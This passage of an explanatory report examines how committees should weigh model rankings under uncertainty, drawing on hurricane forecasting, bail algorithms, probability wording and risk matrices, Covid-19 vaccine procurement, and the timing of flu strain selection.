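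Most of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific. The year had 10 named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). The only Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, came in October, after the period Lowry covers. Conventional models initially forecast that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

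In 2025 the forecasters predicted rapid intensification, when a storm strengthens suddenly, better than the models did in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. In 2026 DeepMind's model predicted storm strength in general about as well as the official forecasts did, and a consensus model beat both. An AI model from the European weather centre forecast tracks well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. Forecasters therefore need to know what each model is good at, as well as which one has the best overall record.

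Forecasters also deliberately give up some accuracy to keep the official track steady. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth between runs, and officials can't keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation. Lowry explains that forecasters therefore change the official track gradually until they are sure a shift is real. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much lower than the official forecast's, but its early forecasts jumped around far more. Average error doesn't measure the disruption these jumps cause, so a less accurate official forecast may still be more useful for planning an evacuation.

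### Why the results differ

Some of the results seem to conflict only because the researchers measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges' choices with what defendants did, and the hurricane center compared its forecasts with real storms. Albright measured how far people moved towards the algorithm, as did Lee and colleagues, but this doesn't show whether people should have moved. The grant studies used later funding decisions as the standard, and those decisions may be wrong.

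People can get good feedback and still do worse than a model. Hurricane forecasters practice regularly and learn the result within days, which meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. Yet they predict storm tracks less accurately than DeepMind's model, perhaps because it learns from the same record of past storms and can use more of it. Bail judges get much worse feedback, because they may hear about a released defendant who reoffends but can't find out whether a detained one would have. Some of them still beat their algorithm, apparently by using relevant facts it didn't have.

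The judges also had a weaker algorithm to improve on. It added up points for a short list of risk factors, although its predictions were nearly as good as those of a more sophisticated model. People who could improve on an old scoring system may not be able to improve on the best new one.

Time may matter as well. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, which gave them little chance to find something the algorithm had missed. Admissions officers had whole files to consider. None of these studies varied the time available, so they can't show how much difference it made.

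Fear of blame fits the Kentucky results better than those from the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. Releasing someone against advice to detain should risk a judge's reputation most, yet the city's judges released defendants in more than half of the cases where the advice was to detain. The advice still seemed to influence them, because release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it changed from release to detain. Fear of blame may therefore discourage overrides without preventing them.

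### A committee's one-off choice

None of these studies tests a committee making a rare, one-off commitment. The bail judges decided alone, and the researchers averaged their results over thousands of cases. The "la Caixa" reviewers checked proposals in pairs, but either could restore a proposal without persuading the other. Hurricane forecasters can correct a mistake six hours later, whereas a flu committee can't easily change the vaccine once manufacturers have started making it.

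A flu committee would also struggle to measure its own skill. If it overrode the ranking in five of its 20 decisions in a decade, and each override had only a 50% chance of being right, it would still have a 19% chance of getting at least four right. Angelova and colleagues could estimate unseen outcomes because many judges handled similar cases. Nobody can do this for rejected vaccines, since only one WHO committee chooses each season's strains.

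The better judges overrode the algorithm as often as the weaker ones did, but they seem to have been better at telling which extra facts were relevant. Before an override, a committee could therefore ask what relevant fact the model lacks and what evidence shows that this fact predicts the outcome. For a flu vaccine, a new antibody test might qualify, but a hunch would not. No single committee makes enough decisions to learn which kinds of reason tend to be right, but researchers could eventually find out if committees in several fields recorded their reasons before they knew the outcomes.

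## How quantified risk is shown and what it changes

The modellers can give a committee the model's 70% probability for the first future as a number alone, a number with a range, the word "likely", or a coloured cell in a grid, or they can leave it out and list candidate A first. Some of these forms omit information the committee needs, and readers often take a different meaning from the one the modellers intended.

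### Numbers, ranges and frequencies

A single figure such as 70% is easy to compare with the 55% threshold, but it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A range from 50% to 80% extends below the threshold, which shows that A's lead isn't secure. The range also needs a stated confidence level, or readers can't tell whether the modellers are nearly certain that it contains the right figure or put the odds at only two to one.

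A protects 60%, 20% or 10% of people, depending on which future occurs, so its expected value of 47% matches none of the possible outcomes. Modellers could make this clearer with counts, which psychologists call natural frequencies. For example, they could say that in ten seasons like this one, the first future would occur about seven times, the second twice and the third once. Readers can then see that A would be the worst choice in three seasons out of ten. Under deep uncertainty, however, this wording may suggest that someone has counted ten such seasons, when nobody has observed them.

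Frequencies are easier to compare when they share a denominator. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) notes that people more often misjudge which of two risks is larger when both are written as "1 in X", such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 500. Writing them as 5 in 500 and 1 in 500 avoids the problem.

Whether a risk is worded as a gain or a loss also matters. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, warn that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest reporting both. For A in the second future, that means reporting that 20 people in 100 are protected and 80 are not.

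Graphs can mislead even experts. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. Flu committees face the same difficulty with antigenic distances. A distance of 1 log2 unit is a twofold difference in titre, while 3 units is an eightfold difference, so "three times as far" greatly understates the larger gap.

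### Words for probability

Many organisations express probability with a fixed set of words, each with an official numerical range. The table shows the scale in the IPCC guidance beside the one in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| IPCC term | Probability | UK intelligence term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |
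| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |

The IPCC's probability bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", while the UK's bands have gaps between them. Other bodies use different ranges for "likely", which means 60–90% for NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, and 55–80% for US intelligence agencies.

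Members of the public often interpret these words very differently from the official scales. Fordham University reports that in a 24-country study, most participants took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean a probability of around 70%, although the IPCC means at least 90%. People tend to interpret the terms as closer to the middle of the scale than intended. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), adds that some readers even reverse the intended order of the terms.

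Readers' interpretations of probability words match the official meanings much more closely when the numbers are printed beside the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. When readers saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ranges by an average of 32%. When the official range appeared in brackets after each word, the overlap rose to 66%. A link to a table of definitions made little difference. In an earlier experiment on IPCC terms, participants opened such a table only about one time in eight.

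The size of the mismatch depends on how researchers measure it. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the full span of the two, so a reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, even though that range lies entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, recalculated the results with a fairer measure, the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official one. Agreement was still highest with brackets, at 82%, compared with 60% with a linked table and 51% with words alone.

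Organisations could also choose ranges closer to what people already understand by probability words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales this way, and readers understood them better than the scales of the IPCC and of US and UK intelligence bodies. No scale can completely fix a word's meaning, though, because readers also adjust it to the seriousness of the event. Training doesn't prevent this. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters who had learned to attach numbers to phrases still gave different numbers when the context changed.

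### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC uses "likelihood" for the probability of an outcome and "confidence" for how well a finding is supported. To set confidence, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean a higher level, but there is no formula for choosing it. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80% or any other probability.

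Under the guidance, authors give a likelihood only when they can put a probability on the outcome. A likelihood with no stated confidence implies high or very high confidence. If authors know only the direction of an effect, or not even that, they describe the evidence and agreement instead of giving a number. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

Two flu models could both give the first future a 70% chance but warrant different levels of confidence, because one draws on several independent kinds of evidence that agree and the other was fitted to 26 observations. A committee with the second model has more reason to wait for another antibody test, if it can, or to prefer a candidate that also does acceptably in the other futures. UK intelligence analysts explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. A flu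 committee would find such an explanation more useful than the label "moderate confidence", because it could then judge whether waiting would help.

Even specialists find the distinction hard to maintain. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, observe that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence". *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors have applied the framework inconsistently. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that putting "high confidence" in brackets after a general statement seems to add no more than "we think that".

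A finding that matters to a decision can be worth reporting even when confidence in it is low. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how the panel has increasingly included findings that matter to policy but have weaker support. A vaccine committee would likewise want to know about a poorly understood variant that could make A nearly useless.

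### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and harm on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and usually a colour. The UK government publishes one in its National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials estimate the percentage chance of a reasonable worst case and turn that percentage into a score from 1 to 5.

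A risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both count as frequent. The first is rated medium because each spill is small enough to count as "negligible" in severity, while the second is rated high. But the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

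In 2008 Cox proved that the grid itself causes the fault. Risk here is frequency multiplied by severity, with severity on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical. Hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe hazard must be rarer to have the same risk. The edges of the cells are vertical and horizontal, so these curves cut across them. For example, a curve might cross a vertical edge with a medium cell on its left and a high cell on its right. A hazard just left of the edge and slightly above the curve then has a larger risk but a lower rating than one just right of the edge and slightly below the curve. The same happens at horizontal edges, so every matrix with more than one rating will rank some pairs of hazards in the wrong order.

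Risk matrix errors are worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix with frequency and severity scales that run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. Frequency is always 0.75 minus severity, and risk is frequency times severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65 and a risk of 0.065, and it is rated medium because its frequency is in the upper half. A hazard with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.40 and a higher risk of 0.14, but it is rated low because both values are in the lower half. Every medium hazard in the example has a smaller risk than every low one, so a coin toss would rank such pairs more accurately than the matrix does.

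Risk matrices may work better on real hazards. Vatanpour and colleagues tested one on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions, where the more severe infections were mostly the rarer ones. The matrix put none of the 12 in the wrong order, and it reversed rankings only after the researchers added made-up hazards that fitted the same pattern. But it gave the same "low" rating to risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Vatanpour and colleagues would still use matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them, while Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods.

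Readers also have trouble with the scales. On many risk matrices, each step multiplies the likelihood (by five on the UK's), but the labels run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the UK public. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 7.6 of 18 questions comparing risks, compared with 7.2 for people who read a short paragraph, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, changing the labels to 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4.

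Anyone who places a hazard in a cell of a risk matrix has already estimated rough ranges for its likelihood and harm. Printing both ranges would keep information that the colour alone doesn't show.

### Ways to show a ranked list

Panels that write medical guidelines often receive rankings of treatments from a network meta-analysis, which combines many trials and can compare treatments that no trial has tested against each other. For example, if one drug beats a placebo by 15 points and another beats it by 11, the estimated difference between the drugs is 4 points.

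Researchers often summarise such a ranking with a score called SUCRA, short for "surface under the cumulative ranking curve". For *K* treatments, it is:

SUCRA = (*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> + … + *F*<sub>*K*−1</sub>) / (*K* − 1)

Here *F*<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability that the treatment's true rank is *j* or better. A treatment certain to be best scores 100%, and one certain to be worst scores 0%. The score also equals the treatment's average probability of beating each of the others.

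Suppose one small trial finds that a new drug improves symptoms by 15 points, with a standard error of 10. Large trials of three older drugs find an improvement of 11 points for each, with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a panel could see the result in any of these forms:

| | New drug | Each older drug |
|---|---|---|
| Order | First | Tied for second |
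| Benefit, with 95% interval | 15 (−5 to 35) | 11 (9 to 13) |
| Plausible ranks | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Chance of being best | 62% | 13% |
| SUCRA | 65% | 45% |

The new drug comes first in the order and has the highest chance of being best and the highest SUCRA. Only the interval for its benefit shows that it might do nothing or even cause harm. It also has a 31% chance of being the worst of the four, which is not in the table. The plausible ranks correctly show that the order is unreliable, but not how much patients stand to gain or lose.

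A treatment can have the highest chance of being best simply because nobody has tested it well. If the small trial had found a benefit of 10 points, smaller than that of any older drug, the new drug would still have the highest chance of being best, at 43% against 19% for each of the others. It would also have a 51% chance of being the worst. SUCRA is calculated from every rank, low as well as high, so it would put the new drug last, with a score of 46% against 51% for each older drug.

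SUCRA can still rank a treatment with weak evidence first, because it normally reflects random error in the trials but not flaws in how researchers ran them. Suppose the true result of the small trial was 10 points, but patients reported 15 because they knew they were taking the new drug. That bias would move the drug from last place to first, and the panel could not tell from the score. The panel therefore needs a rating of the evidence beside each score, as the IPCC reports confidence beside likelihood. The panel also needs the size of the benefit, because a drug that is certain to be the best scores 100% even if it is better by only a tenth of a point.

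Scores with intervals are the best of these forms for a vaccine committee, as long as the modellers also give an interval for the top candidate's lead. Without one, errors that the candidates share can make a secure lead look doubtful.

### Trust and caution

Advisers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Among the public, the loss of trust seems to be small. Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of numbers. The experiments used facts and statistics in the news, so people deciding whether to accept a vaccine might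 react differently.

Seeing probabilities as numbers may make officials more cautious. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 online participants. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who read verbal probabilities. This is evidence against the common worry that numbers create an illusion of rigour and so encourage rash action. But more caution doesn't always mean a better choice. For example, a flu committee that delayed too long for another test could leave manufacturers short of time.

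Less is known about how officials respond to uncertainty in AI output. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* reports that senior decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-based findings when sources that didn't use AI supported them. It recommends standard terms for describing uncertainty in such findings. The university admissions experiment described earlier showed officers only one model's score for each applicant, so it couldn't measure how they would respond to seeing that the models disagreed.

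### False precision

A stronger objection to numbers is that nobody can justify them under deep uncertainty. Manski, who argues for ranges instead of single figures, calls this unsupported precision "incredible certitude". US intelligence officials have made similar complaints. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser quote a 2007 estimate whose writers avoided precise ratings because these "would imply more rigor than we intend". They also quote a 2015 memorandum in which the Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts not to express likelihood in percentages.

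The problem remains when a word replaces the number, because the word can hide a disagreement that affects the choice. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Suppose two committee members agree that the first future is "likely", but one has 52% in mind and the other 78%. By expected value, the first member should choose B and the second A, but they could finish the meeting without discovering this.

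Describing probabilities in vague words also discards useful information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) examined 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to the broad categories implied by common verbal terms for probability made them less accurate. Many of the forecasts concerned one-off political events, for which critics of numerical probabilities would expect precision to be worthless.

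A precise number can still be badly wrong. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners judged whether statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Officials who answered in words were about equally overconfident, so switching to words would have made the bias harder to see without reducing it. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly. These were quick survey answers, and more considered forecasts can be underconfident, as an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found.

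The evidence on whether numbers make overconfidence worse is mixed. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that numbers increased overconfidence when people estimated the probabilities themselves, especially among the least accurate. The larger 2025 study found no meaningful difference between numbers and words. Training experts before asking them for percentages would be sensible.

Manski's objection applies to a single figure of 70%, but not to an honest range such as "between 50% and 80%", which is just as explicit but much less precise. Budescu (2016) recommends that the IPCC let its authors combine a verbal term with a numerical range, such as "Likely (65%–75%)", when the data justify a narrower range than the official one. If experts can't defend even a range, modellers can still report the probability at which the choice would change, which is 55% for the choice between A and B.

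### A page for the committee

Here is how one page might present the choice between A, B and C. The figures come from the worked example, with averages rounded to whole people. The range and the level of confidence are made up.

| People protected out of 100 vaccinated | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the first future arrives | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| If the second future arrives | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| If the third future arrives | 10 | 25 | 35 |
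| Average if the first future has a 50% chance | 38 | 40 | 33 |
| Average if it has a 70% chance (model's estimate) | 47 | 42 | 32 |
| Average if it has an 80% chance | 51 | 43 | 31 |

- **What would change the order:** A has the highest average if the first future has more than a 55% chance. Below 55%, B does. Below 38%, A comes last. These figures assume that the second future is twice as likely as the third.
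- **How sure the modellers are:** Their best estimate is 70%. They have high confidence only that the chance is between 50% and 80%, because they have 26 observations from 13 seasons.
- **What the averages leave out:** The table has no row for a variant that nobody has foreseen, and the protection figures are themselves estimates. The averages also ignore how well each virus grows in eggs or cells.
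- **A question of values:** If members count each person left unprotected by a wrong choice in the second or third future as two, A needs more than a 71% chance of the first future to come out ahead.

The secretariat could hand out the first three rows before the rest and ask each member to privately write down a probability for the first future. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend private estimates because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Members who wrote 45% and 75% would then know that they disagree about the virus. Two members who both wrote 65% but preferred different candidates would know that they disagree about how much a bad season matters or how far to trust their own estimates.

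The page needs testing before anyone relies on it. The secretariat could show it to a few flu specialists who haven't seen the analysis and ask them when B would be better. If they can't find the 55% threshold within a minute or two, the committee probably won't find it during a crowded meeting.

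## Committing before the outcome is known

A committee that must order one vaccine for everyone today has to choose among the three views. Following the ranking leads to A, minimizing the largest regret leads to B, and guarding against the worst case leads to C. The conflict is this sharp only because the committee can't divide the order, postpone it or change it later.

Repetition alone strengthens the case for following the ranking. In the worked example, A has a 70% chance of protecting more people than B in a single season. Over 20 independent seasons with the same payoffs and probabilities, choosing A every time would have a more than 90% chance of protecting more people in total. A government choosing an H5 pandemic vaccine may never face the same choice again, so it can't count on repetition and has to look for ways to divide, postpone or stage the commitment.

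### Dividing the order

Suppose the committee can give A to some people and B to the rest, and each vaccine protects its own group at the rate in the payoff table. If *x* is the share who get A, the regret is 15 − 15*x* in the first future, 20*x* in the second and 10 + 15*x* in the third. The largest of these is smallest when *x* is one sixth, where the first and third are both 12.5. If everyone gets B, the largest regret is 15. Giving some people C doesn't lower the largest regret below 12.5.

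A committee that cares about the worst case can also gain by splitting between B and C. Putting one fifth into B and four fifths into C protects at least 33% of people in every future, compared with at least 30% for C alone.

Splitting is different from choosing a vaccine at random. If the committee rolled a die and gave everyone A on a six and B otherwise, the long-run averages would be the same, but everyone would depend on a single vaccine in any one season.

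Someone who follows the ranking has no reason to split, because the mix of A and B has an expected value of 42.8, 4.2 points below A's. Splitting also means deciding who gets which vaccine, and after the season some people will learn that they got the worse one. WHO split in a sense when it chose two influenza B viruses in February 2026, but it did so because of how the viruses grow, not to spread the risk.

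### Buying several candidates and keeping the winners

A buyer who will see test results before anyone is vaccinated can pay for several candidates, drop the failures and give everyone a vaccine that works. Even a buyer who cares only about expected value has reason to do this, because the vaccine they end up using will be close to the best of the candidates rather than the average.

In 2020, governments bought Covid-19 vaccines before knowing whether they would work. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), the taskforce that chose Britain's vaccines gave any single candidate a 5–10% chance of proving safe and effective. It secured seven candidates. If each had an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 52%. If each had a 5% chance, it was 30%.

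The candidates also need to differ in what could make them fail. Suppose the seven use four technologies, and vaccines that share a technology succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success drops from 52% to 34%. If all seven share one technology, it is 10%, no better than buying a single candidate. A list ordered by each candidate's own chance of success doesn't show these shared risks, so its top seven could all depend on the same untested idea. The taskforce therefore spread its choices over four technologies. The EU also spread its choices, and GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a similar policy in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme.

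The table compares the three portfolios. Most of its figures come from the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), which used the UK and US as benchmarks. The British dose and spending figures come from the National Audit Office (2022), the UK's public spending watchdog.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing body set up or announced (2020) | 18 June | 17 April | 15 May |
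| Candidates | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Doses | Up to 4.6 billion by November 2021 | Over 340 million by October 2021 | 1.7 billion by September 2021 |
| Money | About €71 billion in contracts | £2.9 billion spent | At least $28.2 billion committed |
| Who pays if a vaccine harms someone | Member states, in most cases | Government, under indemnities | Manufacturers are immune from lawsuits |

British regulators eventually approved all seven of the taskforce's vaccines. If each had independently had a 10% chance of approval, the probability of approving all seven would have been one in ten million. The taskforce's estimates were probably too low for the vaccines it bought, because it had picked the most promising of about 190 candidates. The successes may also have had common causes. Three of the approvals came only in 2022, after most people in Britain had received their first two doses.

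The EU's vaccine portfolio was most useful when deliveries fell short. By the end of June 2021, AstraZeneca and Janssen had each delivered only a third of the agreed doses, and extra doses from Pfizer and BioNTech made up the difference. The portfolio was designed to protect against candidates failing in trials, and this happened with one of the eight, which CureVac withdrew after seeing trial results.

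### Who paid for the failures

Buyers paid some of the money before they knew whether a vaccine worked. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) found that the UK had agreed to pay £914 million upfront in its first five contracts. If regulators rejected the vaccine, the government could recover its whole upfront payment under one contract, part under two, and nothing under the other two. Four of the contracts set no limit on what the government might have to pay if a vaccine harmed people.

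The EU had made €2.55 billion in down payments by the end of 2021. These counted towards the price of any doses that member states later bought, but the EU could not always recover them if a vaccine failed. The European Court of Auditors left the CureVac doses out of its calculation of the average price per dose but still counted the CureVac down payment as a cost.

Unused orders were another cost. The UK cancelled 60 million doses from Valneva and cut its Sanofi order from 60 million to 7.5 million. It gave away all 20 million of its Janssen doses and about half of its 100 million AstraZeneca doses. It also spent £127 million on a manufacturing centre in Essex that it never needed for Covid-19 vaccines and that is now used for other advanced therapies.

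The most expensive failure in these sources was at Emergent BioSolutions, which ran an American factory that the US government had helped to fund for emergencies. CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* reports that the company had to discard nearly 400 million Covid-19 vaccine doses because of contamination. An official review partly blamed a lack of regular work at such sites, which suggests that spare capacity may not function in an emergency. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that Emergent had received $330 million by the time the government ended the contract, and that ending it saved another $320 million. Emergent disputes the number of doses, according to Maryland Matters' *Congressional Report*.

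Official reviewers still judged the early commitments worthwhile. Inside Government Contracts' *New GAO report HHS faces outstanding issues as it assumes vaccine responsibilities* (2022) reports that American auditors praised officials for investing in several vaccines before they had complete data, because this sped up production. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* lists the government's willingness to fund vaccines at risk among the reasons for success. These verdicts came after several vaccines had worked, and an equally good portfolio would have looked like a waste of billions if every candidate had failed.

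The auditors were less impressed by how officials compared the candidates. The UK cut about 190 candidates to 23, then ran detailed checks on 12, but its reports did not give those 12 a common numerical score. Officials explained that ministers were deciding case by case as information arrived. The EU did award marks, about 40% of them for production capacity, but they correlated only weakly with how well companies later delivered. Every company that signed in 2020 got at least half marks on every criterion. A portfolio makes ranking errors less damaging because the buyer needs the eventual winners to be on its list but does not need to have ranked them first.

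### The value of waiting

Waiting has value if new information will arrive and the choice can't be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land without knowing how much people would value it later. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it in ten years, but can't restore it after developing it. Preserving it therefore has an extra benefit, now often called option value, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion the same year.

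In the worked example, a committee that knew the future before choosing would pick A in the first future, B in the second and C in the third. Its expected protection would be:

0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 35 = 53.5

Choosing A now gives 47, while choosing once the future is known gives 53.5, a gain of 6.5 points. Delay may reduce protection, for example because people get vaccinated after the season has started. Waiting is still better if that loss is less than 6.5 / 53.5, or about 12%.

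Committee members can agree to wait without agreeing on a probability. If the first future has an 80% chance, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces protection by less than about 8%. At 55%, where A and B are tied, that limit rises to about 19%. A delay that reduces protection by 5% is therefore worthwhile for anyone whose estimate is between 50% and 80%. Once the committee knows which future it faces, the three views also favor the same candidate, which has the highest payoff, no regret and the best worst case.

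Real information is less reliable. Suppose a new test predicts whether the first future is coming, and it is right 80% of the time in either case. The committee would choose A after a positive result and B after a negative one, and expected protection would be 49.3. The test adds 2.3 points, about a third of what perfect knowledge would add, and it justifies a delay only if waiting reduces protection by less than 5%. A test that is right 60% of the time would add nothing, because even after a negative result the first future would still have a 61% chance, above the 55% threshold, and the committee would still choose A. Before postponing a decision, a committee should ask which result would change its choice and how likely that result is.

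Buyers that delay can also be served after those that commit earlier. The EU began buying vaccines one or two months after the UK and the US. Its early contracts gave it no explicit priority if world demand exceeded supply, while four of the UK's first five did. The EU vaccinated people more slowly than either country in early 2021, partly because of supply delays, although 80% of its adults were fully vaccinated by the end of the year.

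### Forecasting flu from closer to the season

A flu committee could choose the strains later without delaying the vaccine if manufacturers needed less time to make it. Huddleston and Bedford tested how much choosing later would improve forecasts of H3N2, the fastest-evolving subtype.

The researchers used virus sequences collected between April 2005 and October 2019, taking 90 a month spread evenly across the world's regions. For each date, they gave a forecasting model only the sequences that would have been available 12, 9, 6 or 3 months earlier. The model estimated each virus's fitness from how much its part of the family tree had been branching and how many probably harmful mutations it carried. The researchers then compared the predicted share of each genetic group with its actual share.

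They also varied how quickly laboratories share sequences. The table shows results for the realistic version, in which a sequence reached the database about three months after sampling. The errors are for groups that already made up at least 10% of viruses, and the last column is the average genetic difference between the predicted and actual virus populations.

| Months ahead | Average error in a group's share (percentage points) | Standard deviation of the error's size | Genetic difference (amino acids) |
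|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 23 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 19 | 19 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 3.9 |

Forecasting 6 months ahead instead of 12 cut the average error by a quarter, from 20 points to 15. Those figures appear in both the results and the discussion of the paper, but its abstract has the error falling "to 25%" of the earlier level, which would be a far larger improvement.

The gain was also uneven. The six-month forecast had a lower total error across all groups than the 12-month forecast on 19 of the 31 dates tested. At 12 months, the model overestimated or underestimated some groups by as much as 78 percentage points, and at six months it still underestimated one by 75.

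Faster sharing of sequences helped less than the researchers had hoped. Cutting the reporting delay from three months to one month halved the spread of errors in estimates of which viruses were circulating at the time. But it hardly changed the 12-month forecasts, and it reduced the average error of both the six-month and three-month forecasts by only two points. Huddleston and Bedford still want faster sharing, partly because laboratories need early notice of a new variant to grow a candidate virus from it.

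This was a retrospective test of one model, originally trained to forecast 12 months ahead. The researchers expect other models to gain by a similar proportion but didn't test any. The errors are in forecasting which viruses spread, and don't measure how many people a vaccine would protect. Choosing later could also let a committee react to a variant that didn't exist at the earlier date, as might have happened with subclade K, and the averages don't show that benefit.

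### mRNA flu vaccines in 2026

Manufacturers make most flu vaccines from viruses grown in chicken eggs, which takes six to eight months. An mRNA vaccine instead carries genetic instructions for making a viral protein, so manufacturers can update it by changing those instructions. Huddleston and Bedford report that regulators approved Covid-19 boosters against the Omicron variant only three months after experts recommended the change. They estimate that mRNA technology could cut the time between choosing a flu strain and the peak of the season from 12 months to 6.

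The FDA approved Moderna's mFlusiva for people aged 50 and over on 5 August 2026 (ABC News, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine*, 2026). It was the first mRNA vaccine approved for seasonal flu (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna*, 2026). The vaccine has full approval for people aged 50 to 64. For those aged 65 and over, approval is conditional on a further study to confirm the benefit.

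A trial during the 2024–25 season compared mFlusiva with a standard-dose vaccine in nearly 41,000 people across 11 countries. Shroff (2026), in *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA*, reports about 27% fewer cases with mFlusiva (a relative efficacy of 26.6%). If the standard vaccine prevented 40% of illness, mFlusiva would prevent about 56%. A difference that large could matter more than the choice between two closely ranked strains, but it comes from a single season, and the trial didn't compare mFlusiva with the high-dose vaccines that many older people get.

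CIDRAP's *Moderna’s mRNA flu vaccine gets thumbs up from federal vaccine panel* describes how, before the approval, the FDA refused in February to review the application because of that choice of comparison, then reversed its decision a week later. Its advisory committee went on to vote 9–0 in favour for both age groups. A year earlier, the US health department had wound down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, including a contract with Moderna for an H5N1 bird flu vaccine. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) reports the department's reason, that such vaccines don't work against respiratory infections like flu. The trial is strong evidence against that claim for seasonal flu, but manufacturers deciding whether to build faster factories will have noticed how quickly policy can change.

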